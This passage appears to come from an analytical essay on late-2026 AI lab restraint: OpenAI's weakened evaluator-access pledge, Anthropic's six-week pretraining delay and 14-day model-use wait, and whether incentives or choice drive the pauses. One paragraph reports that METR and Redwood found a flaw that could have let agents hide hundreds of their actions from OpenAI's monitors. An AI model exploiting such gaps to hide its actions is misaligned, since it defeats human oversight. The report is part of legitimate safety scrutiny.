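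In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but says they don't give the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI diluted a commitment about two months after making it, and a weaker joint standard made that easier. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic wasn't providing the full promised access either.

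Competition explains some of this retreat. The labs feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and they considered barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once. This concern is real if "employee-like" is taken literally, because employees of one lab don't normally inspect another. But it doesn't explain why a lab would want a say over conclusions that contain no secrets.

Even limited access can help. In October METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

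### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

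Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

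Smaller research projects continued, which UA.News says will make up for part of the lost time. The company had also launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay wasn't a response to a particular incident, Amodei said. It still protected one of Anthropic's most valuable assets, since anyone who stole the weights would have the model itself. Six weeks also looks short given METR's finding. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago, even a complete six-week stop would leave it with 92 weeks of progress in a year, measured at last year's pace.

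According to the essay, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, though it may use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, so he accepts a wait four to six times as long if rivals must wait too. Because his beliefs are the same in both cases, the difference suggests that competition shortens the wait Anthropic will adopt on its own.

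Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, so some of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new rule. The rest is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the delay. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes close to comparing one leader under two levels of pressure, but it compares what Anthropic does with what Amodei only says he would accept.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the voluntary wait of 14 days per generation is far too short. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when only stopping is safe. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

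Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports, but they didn't match Anthropic's waiting period.

### Did restraint start to pay?

A lab's leaders may have stopped because they were free to and thought it right, or because changed incentives had made stopping the better business decision. By September the labs faced angry legislators, calls to ban the most advanced AI and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

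Competition for staff can also favor restraint. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without the August pause even more researchers would have left OpenAI, which had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits give this reason to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters.

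So competition can sometimes favor safety. A lab that fears losing its researchers may pause to keep its place at the frontier, which is the same reason other labs hurry.

Investors seemed to approve as well. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds were also buying, and some investors were reacting to Amodei's statement in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, with Claude's help. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Anthropic's rise may have reflected confidence in Claude's abilities rather than approval of the delay.

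Planned share sales are a weaker explanation than they seem. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. If the company had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would probably have advertised it before the sale. OpenAI paused in September, after Altman had already put off its listing. Both companies may still have wanted to impress investors in general, since they will need more money.

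Lobbying also offers evidence about motives. In September, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Those efforts are more consistent with finding voluntary restraint useful than with wanting to be bound, although OpenAI may have objected only to how the bills were written.

### Restraint without a public incident

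Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is the best evidence against the view that outside pressure explains the pauses. If it did, labs should rarely hold back without public scrutiny, but Anthropic withheld the model from February to June, before any of the summer's incidents had become public. Amodei wrote in October, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The company began withholding the model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause.

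The government also took an interest after April 7, when Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could find and exploit security flaws. Outside pressure may therefore explain why Anthropic withheld the model in the later months, but it explains the first weeks much less well. However, Amodei described the cost of withholding it only afterward, while defending his company. A lab can also earn money from a withheld model by offering it to selected partners, or use it to speed up its own research. A lab short of chips may also have commercial reasons to postpone a wide release.

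The big American labs all faced the same legislators and public mood, and all had reported cyber incidents. Yet Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents had drawn the most attention, stopped parts of their work. They may have done so because they were under more scrutiny or because their leaders differed from Google's, and one autumn isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

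If labs keep pausing or withholding releases after investigators and journalists lose interest, that would be better evidence of individual choice. So would a pause that became public only through evaluators or former employees. If the pauses stop once the Federal Trade Commission closes its inquiry or a rival takes a clear lead, incentives will seem the better explanation.

Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders won't know when training starts. METR's team inside the company might know, if its access is as broad as Anthropic promised.
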